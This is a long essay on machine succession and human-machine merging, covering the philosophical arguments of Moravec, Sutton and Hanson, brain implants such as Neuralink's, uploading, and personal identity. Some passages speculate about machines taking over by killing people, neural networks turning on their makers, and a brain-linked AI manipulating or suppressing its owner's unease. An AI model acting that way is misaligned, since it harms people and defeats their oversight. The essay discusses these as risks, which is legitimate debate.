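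People who defend replacement usually expect the machines to be conscious. Moravec saw the beginnings of awareness in a robot's internal model of the world. Minsky had "no patience" with philosophers who thought machines would lack a vital ingredient, because he believed they were assuming a magical spark with no detectable properties. He thought a machine that got stuck, noticed and tried another approach would certainly seem conscious to anyone who watched it. Today's AI agents do this routinely, but people still disagree about whether they are conscious. Such behaviour has not settled the question as Minsky expected, though this doesn't refute his theory of the mind.

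A defender of replacement could reply that we don't need to be certain machines are conscious. If conscious machines would have a million times as much experience as people, a 1 per cent chance that they are conscious still gives an expected total 10,000 times the human one. But more experience is better only if it is good, and a million times as much suffering would be far worse than human extinction. The calculation also favours waiting, because replacing people would be irreversible, while a century spent studying consciousness would be a very short delay compared with the ages in which machines might flourish.

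### Successors that took the world by killing

Finally, suppose the machines have wonderful lives but took over the world by killing everyone. Both premises can still be true, because they concern only what the future contains. The problem is the further premise that people should give way whenever the result would be better. Many people today live good lives on land that others took by killing the inhabitants, but those good lives do not justify the killing. Living people have a claim not to be killed, and the happiness of whoever comes next doesn't cancel that claim.

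Moravec saw some of this difficulty and tried to provide for people who wanted to stay human. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he proposed taxing robot companies to pay everybody a pension, with the starting age gradually lowered towards birth. He called this humanity's "long, comfortable retirement". Anyone who wanted to grow far beyond human limits would have to give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth, and would receive a payment to set up home in space.

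Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, also said that in space the laws built into robot companies would matter less and less as the companies redesigned themselves. Any being that failed to keep up with its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and its materials and useful thoughts would be put to another's purposes. He thought this might be routine for humans who waited too long on Earth before leaving to transform themselves. If so, the promised freedom in space would be worth much less to anyone who left late.

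Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary. This rules out a takeover in which machines kill people, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since people can't consent to something they have no power to refuse. He could answer that succession is inevitable for the world as a whole while each person remains free to take no part. That answer works only if the successors leave the people who decline enough land, energy and protection to survive, and whether they would do so depends largely on what they value.

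Sutton also pointed out that most of humanity has never had a say over who controls atomic bombs or nation states. He is right, but people who had no say over the bomb were still entitled to object to it.

### What machine children would inherit

Parents accept that their children will outlive them partly because they expect the children to resemble them. Children have human brains, grow up in human families and usually come to care about some of the same things as their parents. People who compare intelligent machines to children assume that the machines would inherit human values in a similar way.

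The economist Robin Hanson argues that AI systems are literally humanity's descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (Overcoming Bias), he defines descendants as later things that resemble an earlier thing because it caused them to. On this definition, a novel is a descendant of its author, and AI systems are descendants of humanity because they inherit so much of its culture. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, so he thinks we should see future AIs as descendants rather than rivals.

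Hanson is right that today's AI systems inherit a lot from people, since developers train them on human writing. But calling them descendants doesn't settle how we should treat them, because parents may also have a duty to stop a violent child. One reply to Hanson is that people care about humanity and the particular people they know, but rarely about descendants as such. Hanson himself says the descendants most worth indulging are those that do the least harm to other descendants, and a machine that displaced our biological children would do badly by that standard.

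Machine succession differs from an ordinary change of generations mainly because machines would replace people's children as well as the people themselves. Parents die in either case, but ordinarily their children succeed them.

Sutton compared people to Neanderthals who gave rise to *Homo sapiens*, but this example helps his critics, because Neanderthals would have had no obvious reason to be proud of us. They were mostly cousins of our ancestors rather than their parents, and apart from some interbreeding, they died out after our ancestors moved into their territory.

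Patel objected that even real kinship offers little comfort, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He suggested giving AI robust values, such as honesty and a refusal to pursue harmful goals, much as parents try to raise decent children without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, but Patel's proposal does not require universal values, since parents who disagree about ethics still mostly teach their children not to lie.

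The more serious difficulty is that people may not be able to do this reliably. Sutton described AI as intelligence that people design and understand, whereas they have children without understanding how minds work. Moravec once expected something similar, with programmers writing each ability into a robot, but by 2026 he had changed his mind. Huxiu reports him as saying that neural networks develop their abilities from data, that people will be unable to control them, and that an Oedipal conflict is possible, in which the machines turn on their human parents. He still thought people would have to make way for machines.

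### The charge of species prejudice

Defenders of succession often accuse their opponents of speciesism, a prejudice in favour of one's own species comparable to racism. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a speciesist for wanting to protect humanity from AI. Sutton warned Patel against feeling entitled, as if people should always get their way because they were here first.

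If a machine can suffer, its suffering matters, and ignoring it because the machine is made of silicon would be prejudice. But a person can accept this and still want humanity to continue, just as parents can save their own child before a stranger's without believing that the stranger's child is worth less.

In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity without claiming that humans matter most in the universe. He thought the universe had no point of view from which anything could matter more or less. If Williams was right, Sutton can't appeal to the universe's point of view, and his position rests only on his own enthusiasm for a certain kind of future. A critic can answer that racists also appeal to loyalty, so loyalty to a group, whether a family or a species, can't excuse serious harm to outsiders.

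In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) compares Thiel's hope of radically transforming people with the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which favoured certain groups within the human species. The comparison is a useful warning to anyone who thinks less able minds should be replaced by more able ones. It is weaker against Thiel, because much of the evil of eugenics lay in coercion and he spoke of people being able to change themselves.

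The force of the charge of prejudice also depends on whether conscious machines already exist. A decision not to build them wrongs no machine, because none exists to be deprived of anything. Once they exist, they may have claims of their own. Sutton has argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical and that some might be more like citizens than tools, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* Moravec, although proud of such machines as our "mind children", wrote in 1994 that people should have few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build them to enjoy it.

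## Merging with machines: cyborgs, uploads and transbiological humans

Transhumanists propose that humans merge with machines instead of being replaced by them. Merging means joining a human mind with a machine closely enough that the two count as one thinker. Proposals differ mainly in how much of the thinking stays in the brain. In the loosest form, a person uses outside tools or works in a team with a computer. Implants go further by reading signals from the brain or writing signals into it. Engineers might later replace parts of the brain with devices that do the same work. The most extreme proposal is uploading, which copies or transfers a whole mind to a computer.

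The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that even a notebook can be part of a mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address as automatically as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of his memory because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. A phone could meet the same conditions for telephone numbers. A chatbot meets them less well, because a sensible user checks its answers. An AI agent that works independently is more like an employee than a part of the user's memory.

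### Cyborgs, transhumans and posthumans

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in *Cyborgs and Space* (1960). They thought astronauts should adapt their bodies to space instead of taking Earth's environment with them. Added devices would regulate the body without conscious attention, leaving the astronaut "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Their example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that slowly injected chemicals.

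A cyborg now means a living person with technology built into how their body or brain works. This includes anyone with a pacemaker or a cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals in the hearing nerve. Surgeons had fitted more than a million cochlear implants by 2022. Most cyborgs are therefore patients, and their implants have not made them more intelligent than other people.

A transhuman is a being between human and posthuman, still recognisably human but with abilities beyond the normal range. Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) describes posthumans as possible future beings whose basic capacities exceed ours so radically that they are "no longer unambiguously human". Scholars in the humanities often use "posthuman" differently. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, posthumanists reject the idea that humans are exceptional and in control of their own future.

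"Transbiological" has no settled meaning. The anthropologist Sarah Franklin, in *The Cyborg Embryo* (2006), used "transbiology" for living things that laboratories help to make, such as embryos from in vitro fertilisation. The sense that matters for the singularity is closer to the subtitle of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *When Humans Transcend Biology*. Here a transbiological human is a person, or a person's continuation, whose mind no longer depends mainly on biology. An uploaded mind would qualify, but a person who controls a computer through a brain implant does not, because their brain still does their thinking.

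### Vinge's amplification projects

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification would probably reach superhuman intelligence more easily than a separate AI would. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, so engineers could build on a working mind without first fully understanding it. He thought amplification was already happening, though the people developing it mostly didn't recognise it. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

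He proposed several projects that computer scientists could start at once:

- Programs that combine human intuition with a computer's power on problems usually left to machines.
- Art that merges a computer's ability to generate images with a person's taste.
- Chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers.
- Access to computers and networks without having to sit at a desk.
- Decision-support systems that take guidance from the user as well as giving it.
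- Networks that make a group of people more effective than its members, by separating their expertise from their egos.
- The worldwide internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought might lead to the singularity before anything else on the list.

Most of these ways of combining people with computers now exist in some form. Garry Kasparov played a match with computer assistance in 1998, smartphones let people use computers away from their desks, and people guide chatbots by correcting them. None of this has clearly produced a superhuman thinker. It has also become harder to tell how much the human contributes, since leading AI systems now do very well on many written tests without human help.

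Vinge's other projects involved the body, and he considered artificial limbs connected to nerves a promising near-term step. Direct links into the brain might work even if surgeons did not place them precisely, because people could learn to use them. He thought a link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but engineers would need to understand the fine structure of vision and place a vast web of electrodes with great precision. Adding such a connection without giving up an existing sense would be much harder.

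Vinge suggested solving this last problem by implanting the electrodes while an embryo's brain was forming, so that the brain could grow around them. He wanted researchers to try it with animals, and did not expect any gain in intelligence in the first years. In 2025 a team led by Jia Liu at Harvard University did part of this by placing soft, stretchable electronics in tadpole embryos. The electronics spread through the brain as it grew, and the team used them to record brain activity, whereas Vinge had hoped to give the animals new senses.

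### Kurzweil's nanobots

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described a much closer merger using nanobots, robots no larger than blood cells that would travel through the capillaries of the brain. They would first scan the brain from the inside, which he expected to become possible during the 2020s. Later they would exchange signals with neurons to create virtual reality and add computing power to a person's thinking. He thought the end of the 2030s was a conservative date for uploading. He predicted that by 2045, the nonbiological intelligence created in a single year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

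In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects humans to merge with machines. He expects that in the 2030s nanobots will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most responsible for language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He compares this with the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which made language and art possible. He expects that in the early 2040s nanobots will copy the information that makes up a living person's memories and personality, and that by 2045 the merger will have expanded human intelligence a millionfold.

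In this vision, people could become transbiological without having any neurons removed. Suppose computers start by doing one hundredth as much of a person's thinking as the brain does, and their contribution doubles every year while the brain's stays the same. The computers would overtake the brain in the seventh year. After twenty years they would do about 10,000 times as much, leaving the brain with roughly 0.01 per cent of the total. Whether the result was still the same thinker would depend on how closely the brain and the computers worked together, which the doubling rate does not determine.

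The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the spaces between brain cells are too small for nanobots to move through. Kurzweil can answer that the nanobots would stay in the capillaries, which pass close to nearly every neuron, but they would then have to detect the signals of single neurons through the capillary wall without blocking blood flow. The company Synchron already records brain signals from inside a large blood vessel, though Live in the Future notes that this method picks up fewer neurons than electrodes in the brain tissue do.

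Linden also thought that Kurzweil had confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it, since the data grow exponentially but insight does not. Machine learning weakens this objection, because software can now learn to interpret brain signals that nobody fully understands, but it does not help build the nanobots. Kurzweil expected them to begin scanning brains in the 2020s. As of late 2026, with little more than three years of the decade left, no nanobot of the kind he described exists.

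### Warwick, Musk and Altman

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, tested a modest merger with machines on himself. In 1998 a surgeon put a radio chip in his arm, and a computer in his building then opened doors and switched on lights as he approached. The chip did little more than a key card does. *The Application of Implant Technology for Cybernetic Systems* (2003), by Warwick and colleagues, describes an experiment that went much further. In March 2002, surgeons in Oxford implanted 100 electrodes in a nerve in his left arm, where they stayed for about three months.

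The electrodes could both read from the nerve and stimulate it. When Warwick opened and closed his hand in New York, a robotic hand in Reading copied the movement over the internet. Sensors in its fingertips sent back a signal that let him judge its grip. He also learned to sense nearby objects through an ultrasonic device that stimulated the nerve faster as they came closer. His wife Irena had electrodes in her arm too, and each could feel a pulse when the other moved a hand. Warwick was healthy, so the experiment was an attempt at enhancement. But the electrodes were in his arm, not his brain, and the couple could exchange only simple pulses.

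Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain implants. When he presented its technology in 2019, he said the long-term aim was "a sort of symbiosis with artificial intelligence". He argued that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast connection would let them "go along for the ride". Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk still thinks humans and machines may become one. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe in patients.

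Sam Altman took a broader view in a December 2017 blog post, also called *The Merge*. He thought the merge had begun a few years earlier, because phones directed what people did and social media determined how they felt. It might continue through electrodes in the brain, or people might become close friends with a chatbot. He said a merge was probably humanity's best-case scenario. However, influence alone is not a merger by the definition used here, because a newspaper or social media feed can shape what people think without becoming part of their minds.

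Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million, with OpenAI among the investors. The company wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. It plans to send and receive information with methods such as ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain without an implant in its tissue. If this works, healthy people might accept it far more readily than brain surgery. The announcement described a long research programme but no device ready for patients.

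### Brain implants in late 2026

Neuralink has the largest group of users. Its N1 implant sits in a hole in the skull and has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* (2026). A surgical robot inserts the threads into the part of the brain that controls movement. When a paralysed man tries to move his hand, the electrodes record nearby neurons' activity, and software converts it into cursor movements. The human cerebral cortex contains about 16 billion neurons, so the implant has one electrode for every 16 million of them.

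Musk promised on the last day of 2025 that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026. The company had 21 participants at the end of January, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and by late November it reported more than 30. Seven of them are in a British study, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. According to Veeva's *Precise robotically implanted brain computer interface*, the original American study excluded healthy volunteers and required severe paralysis from a spinal injury or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. So the trials provide no evidence about whether an implant can make a healthy person more capable.

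Participants have gained a great deal from Neuralink's implant. Tesla Mag lists a medical student who uses his for up to 17 hours a day, a woman who took up digital art after twenty years of paralysis, and a man who fed himself with a robotic arm. The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, lost the use of many electrodes when threads pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery. Neuralink then changed its methods. By the company's own account, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and the device has caused no serious adverse events.

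On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study required before a company can apply to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant itself has not been approved and that Neuralink has not said how many people will take part. Participants should expect to take part for about 24 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), and the agency's review could then take another 12 to 18 months. If Neuralink waited for the full two years of results, it could hardly begin selling the implant before late 2029, and then only to people with severe paralysis. Live in the Future reports that China's regulator had already approved an implant from the company Neuracle in March 2026, which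 lets people with spinal injuries close an air-powered glove by thinking about moving their hand.

A forum post, *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, describes a scenario in which Neuralink's engineers receive implants that make them better at designing implants. Better implants would then make the engineers smarter still, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but with humans doing the designing. No existing implant raises general intelligence, so this cycle has not started. Surgery and clinical trials would also limit its speed. If each generation of implants took three years and made its designers 10 per cent better, their ability would take about 22 years to double.

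### How fast people can communicate through an implant

Researchers often measure cursor control by asking a participant to click on highlighted squares in a grid. A common formula for the rate is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. In a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts for about 9.8 bits, because it picks one possibility out of many. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second, which on such a grid would mean about 69 correct clicks a minute. The company said this beat most able-bodied people. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories use different tasks and methods, so their records are not always comparable.

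Neuralink reached that rate by training its software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from participants. The larger benefit may be the time saved on recalibrating the software, which is needed because brain signals drift from day to day. Participants had been spending about ten minutes a day on this, and some now need only ten minutes a week.

For people who cannot speak, decoding attempted speech is more useful than moving a cursor. In its first week, one Neuralink participant's speech implant produced 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). In 2023, a Stanford University team reached 62 words a minute, but about 24 per cent of the words were wrong. The table converts words into bits by assuming five characters per word and one bit per character, a rough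 figure that accounts for the predictability of English.

| Method | Reported rate | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, three participants in a 2017 Stanford study | | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Typing with imagined finger movements, Neuralink | up to 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, Stanford, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Attempted speech, one Neuralink participant, 2026 | 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
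| Able-bodied person with a mouse | | 8 to 10 |
| Cursor, Neuralink's record, 2026 | | 11.3 |
| Ordinary conversation | about 160 words a minute | 13 |

The figures for text do not subtract errors, and the cursor formula treats every square as equally likely, so small differences between rows mean little. But all the rates are of the same order of magnitude as ordinary speech and typing. Musk predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would exceed the world record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come", as quoted in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh had reached 8 bits a second that spring, and Neuralink's own record has since risen by about 40 per cent, to roughly a ninth of the 100 bits a second that Vinge wanted for stroke victims.

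Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, claims more than 200 bits a second for its Connexus implant, which it says is 10 to 20 times the rate in Neuralink's trials. The company got this figure by measuring how much information about tones it could read from the brains of sheep that were listening to them. The test shows that the hardware can carry a lot of data, but it doesn't measure how fast a person could use the implant to communicate.

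Methods that require no surgery are also improving. *Text without typing* describes Brain2Qwerty v2, which Meta and several research institutes trained on 90 hours of recordings from nine people as they typed. The system guesses the characters from magnetic signals outside the head, then a language model corrects them. These corrections make it less clear who wrote the sentence, since the model replaces the characters guessed from brain signals with what people usually write. The scanner is also far too large to wear.

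In the autumn of 2026 Neuralink connected an implant to Grok, an AI system from another of Musk's companies. A participant with ALS could give a command in his head, and Grok would take over his computer to carry it out. He also telephoned his wife with a synthetic voice driven by his brain signals. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink tested these prototypes with only one participant and has published no detailed data on their reliability. This is the nearest thing yet to Musk's symbiosis with AI, but it isn't a merger in the sense used here, because Grok carries out the man's instructions just as it could for someone who typed them.

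### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, doubt that a better connection would make people much faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimated that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, each carrying about one bit. They found rates of the same order in tasks as different as solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and memorising a pack of cards. They predicted that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

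At that rate, a person conveys 36,000 bits in an hour. A connection running at the million bits a second that Vinge imagined for the optic nerve would carry them in 0.036 seconds, so it would be idle 99.999 per cent of the time if it carried only what the person had decided to say.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that the estimate of 10 bits a second leaves out most of what the brain does. A typist also keeps her balance, controls dozens of muscles and adjusts her fingers when a key sticks, all of which takes a great deal of information that never appears in the text. They are right that the estimate can't be the speed of the whole brain. Their objection is a reason to expect much better artificial limbs, which could use this information about movement, but it gives less reason to expect faster conversation with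 an AI, because controlling a hand smoothly doesn't help a person decide sooner what to write.

Information already enters the brain much faster than it leaves it. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, ten times Vinge's figure for an artificial connection. But these bits describe patterns of light, and most never affect what a person does. People read only a few words a second, even though the eye could transmit a whole page almost at once.

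A fast connection would therefore have to carry something other than finished sentences. The two halves of the brain exchange signals through about 200 million nerve fibres, without either having to put its half of a thought into words. Vinge suggested that in a world of merged minds, people might tell self from other by the bandwidth of the connection. By that measure, an implant with 1,024 electrodes joins a person to a computer far more loosely than the two halves of a brain are joined to each other. Adding electrodes would not be enough, because the computer would also need to interpret half-formed thoughts, and the brain would need to learn to use the signals it sent back.

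### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Moravec's *Mind Children* contains a well-known thought experiment about gradually replacing a brain with a computer. A robot surgeon examines a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that behaves exactly as the layer does. The patient can switch between the layer and the program, and if he notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and a computer runs the patient's mind.

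Nobody has replaced a thinking part of a human brain in this way. The closest work concerns the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. The researchers used a computer model to identify the pattern of activity that accompanied successful remembering in each patient, then stimulated the hippocampus with that pattern. The patients' scores on memory tests improved by about 35 per cent. The device helped a living hippocampus work better but could not have replaced it.

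Uploading would require copying everything in the brain that matters to the mind. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, divides the task into three steps: scanning a brain in sufficient detail, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on a powerful enough computer. Scanning at this level of detail currently means cutting a dead brain into very thin slices and photographing them with an electron microscope.

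In 2024, an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. The same year, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex that took up 1,400 terabytes. At that level of detail, a map of a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes.

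Copying a mind would also take more than a wiring diagram. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does, partly because the diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect one another or how chemicals in the body change their behaviour. Research on the fly is more encouraging. In 2024 a simple simulation based on its wiring diagram correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. To meet Kurzweil's dates for uploading, researchers would have to get from there to simulating a human personality within about fifteen years.

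### Whether an upload would be the same person

Even a perfect emulation of a person might be only a copy. Chalmers raised this worry in the 2010 paper where he also argued for an intelligence explosion. Suppose engineers scan a man, Dave, without harming him and run the result on a computer. The original Dave still exists, so the program is someone else. If the scan had destroyed his brain, the program would be exactly the same, and it is hard to see why Dave's death would make that program him.

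Chalmers also made a more hopeful argument. In it, engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month with circuits that work in the same way. Dave surely survives the first month, as people survive small strokes. If he survives each month's replacement, he survives all hundred and ends up as a transbiological human. A critic can reply that many small losses can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. But Dave behaves no differently after each replacement, so the critic has to say what Dave is losing. For this reason, Chalmers thought gradual uploading was the safest kind, and he was less sure that anyone would survive other kinds.

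Vinge saw a further difficulty that would remain even if uploading worked perfectly. He argued that a mind that stayed the same size could not live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. It would have to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the larger mind could have with the original. He also expected such minds to copy and merge parts of themselves as their work required, so it might become impossible to count them. A person could pass safely through every stage of Chalmers's gradual replacement and still, after enough centuries of growth, have less in common with her original self than with the minds around her.

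## Whether merging would keep humans from being left behind

People who favour merging with machines often present it as protection. Musk argues that even a benign AI would leave ordinary humans behind. In the Jim Rutt Show episode *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism*, McConaghy, a technologist, discussed his essay on brain-computer interfaces as a "pragmatic path to compete" with superintelligence. If people became the superior intelligence themselves, no separate intelligence would outstrip them. They would keep their values, so nobody would have to work out how to give a machine human values from scratch.

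Vinge hoped for the same thing. If people could shape the singularity to fit their most extravagant hopes, he wrote, "humans themselves would become their own successors". He hoped that their knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice followed.

Merging can protect people only if they merge before a machine superintelligence displaces them. The merged minds must also keep up with machines that have no biological parts. The people who merge must survive the process, keep caring about human beings, and treat anyone who doesn't merge decently.

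### The race against separate machines

Eden described a race between artificial and posthuman superintelligence, whose outcome might lead to either the best or the worst developments in human history. He summed it up with a question from the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce, "Will our successors be our descendants?"

Vinge expected enhancing humans to be easier than building machine intelligence, because engineers could build on a mind that already worked. Machine learning has weakened this argument, since AI developers can train a network without first understanding the brain. Enhancement also involves a living brain, which is harder to upgrade than an AI product, where a company can give millions of customers a new model overnight. Anders Sandberg, who studied the feasibility of uploading with Bostrom, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* that he can upgrade his phone at a shop,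 but for a neural upgrade he would have to go to a hospital and have something removed from his brain.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that healthy people would use brain implants for enhancement any time soon. Surgery can cause infection, bleeding and mental decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Healthy people would want a large benefit before taking such risks, though a paralysed person may accept them. Bostrom thought people could get most of the benefits by using a computer outside the body with their eyes and hands.

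The medical risks may fall as surgeons gain experience, but that takes time. Neuralink's implant for paralysed patients is unlikely to be on sale before late 2029, whereas OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies often miss such targets, but OpenAI could be several years late and still finish before anyone develops an implant that makes healthy people more intelligent, since no existing implant does that.

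Changing human genes would probably be slower still. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce expected the gains from choosing and editing the genes of future children to build up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He thought adults could go faster by editing genes in their own bodies, for example by adding an extra copy of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. Mice with extra copies learn better, but they also seem more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggested a second edit to reduce the pain and admitted that such complications would soon multiply. He also acknowledged that proper trials in long-lived humans would take decades.

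But Pearce thinks better AI would speed up enhancement rather than just compete with it, because people could use AI to simulate genetic changes before making them. He expected "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement". This is plausible while AI remains a tool. But if machines overtake people first and then help them catch up, people have to get safely through a period in which the machines are superior. Merging can't protect them during that period because it hasn't happened yet, so they would need machines that were already willing to help.

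Bostrom gave another reason why enhancement might not let humans keep up with machines. Sending more data into the brain would do little for a person's thinking unless engineers also upgraded the parts that make sense of the data, which include almost all of the brain. A device that could do the work of almost all of a brain would be an AGI, so anyone able to build a complete merger could already build a separate machine with the same abilities. This argument does not apply to a partial merger. Engineers might learn to replace some parts of the brain long before others, and for a time a hybrid could do things that neither a person nor a machine could do alone.

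On present evidence, AI will probably advance faster than the technology for merging with it unless people slow AI down. Anyone relying on merging for protection therefore has good reason to support slower AI development, which would give researchers more time for surgery, trials and gene therapy.

### The speed limit on a hybrid mind

Even if people merged in time, their brains could hold them back. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole task can get. As a rough illustration, suppose a woman can solve a problem in ten hours, and a machine connected to her brain takes over 90 per cent of the thinking. Even if the machine is infinitely fast, she still needs an hour for her part, so together they are at most 10 times faster than she was alone. For them to be 1,000 times faster, her brain could do at most 0.1 per cent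 of the original thinking, which would take her 36 seconds.

| Share of the thinking left to the brain | Speed-up if the machine is 1,000 times faster than the brain | Speed-up if the machine is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| None | 1,000 | no limit |

Nobody knows how to divide real thinking into percentages like these. The calculation also assumes that the brain and the machine never work at the same time, though they might. And the machine could use its speed to consider more possibilities in the same hour instead of finishing sooner. A hybrid might therefore be far better than a person at designing a bridge, where an hour's delay does no harm. But it would be at a serious disadvantage defending a computer network against a separate AI, because the faster side can act many times before the slower one responds.

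Chess gives some idea of how long a human partner remains useful. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won a tournament open to teams of humans and computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, and a player who overrules the program usually chooses a worse move. A faster connection between the player's brain and the program would not give the player better moves to suggest.

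Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, concluded that people who wanted to think as fast and as powerfully as machines would probably have to give up their biological brains altogether. Kurzweil expected this to happen gradually. As Weir (2024) notes in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that people would probably keep the biological part of their intelligence for a while, but that it would "become of increasingly little consequence".

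If they are right, merged minds can keep pace with machines only by becoming less and less biological. Whether such minds would still be human depends on what matters about being human. They would not belong to the biological species, but they might keep human memories, friendships and jokes. That would not satisfy Pearce, who thinks digital computers are "zombies" with no conscious experience. He expects our successors to keep an organic core. This would make them more recognisably our descendants, but it would also slow them down if the core had to take part in much of their thinking.

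### Letting the brain set the goals

A defender of merging can answer that the brain doesn't need to do much of the thinking as long as it sets the goals. The owner of a shipping company chooses where her ships go without steering any of them. A hybrid whose human brain set its goals might likewise remain human in the way that matters most, even if that brain did only a millionth of the thinking.

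The difference in speed still causes trouble. If the machine part thinks a million times faster than the brain, as in Vinge's example of the prisoner, ten minutes of human reflection are equivalent to 19 years for the machine part. It must either wait or settle many questions by itself. Some of these will concern goals, because people often find out what they want only when they see the choices.

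A larger difficulty is that connecting an AI to somebody's brain won't make it faithfully pursue the goals people give it. If the AI has other goals, the connection could give it a direct way to influence the person giving the orders. If engineers can build a separate AI that does pursue people's goals faithfully, people can direct it from a keyboard and don't need to merge with it to be safe.

Merging might still make the problem easier. An implant could let the machine detect that its owner was uneasy about a plan before she put the feeling into words, giving it more information about what she wanted. But the machine might also learn to suppress her unease. Her protection would then depend on the machine's goals, just as it does when the machine is separate.

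### Surviving the change

If people have to give up their brains to keep pace with machines, merging protects them only if they survive the loss. Weir distinguishes three questions: whether technology could reproduce what a nervous system does, whether the result would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person.

To test whether a person would stay conscious while merging with a machine, Chalmers imagines tiny robots replacing a man's neurons one at a time. Each replacement responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, so his behaviour never changes, and if he said he was conscious before, he still says so at the end. If he is no longer conscious by then, his consciousness must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually. Sudden loss would mean that a single neuron, or part of one, made the difference between a rich conscious life and none. Gradual loss would mean that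 at some stage he might see only in black and white while sincerely believing that he saw colours. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that the man would probably stay conscious throughout.

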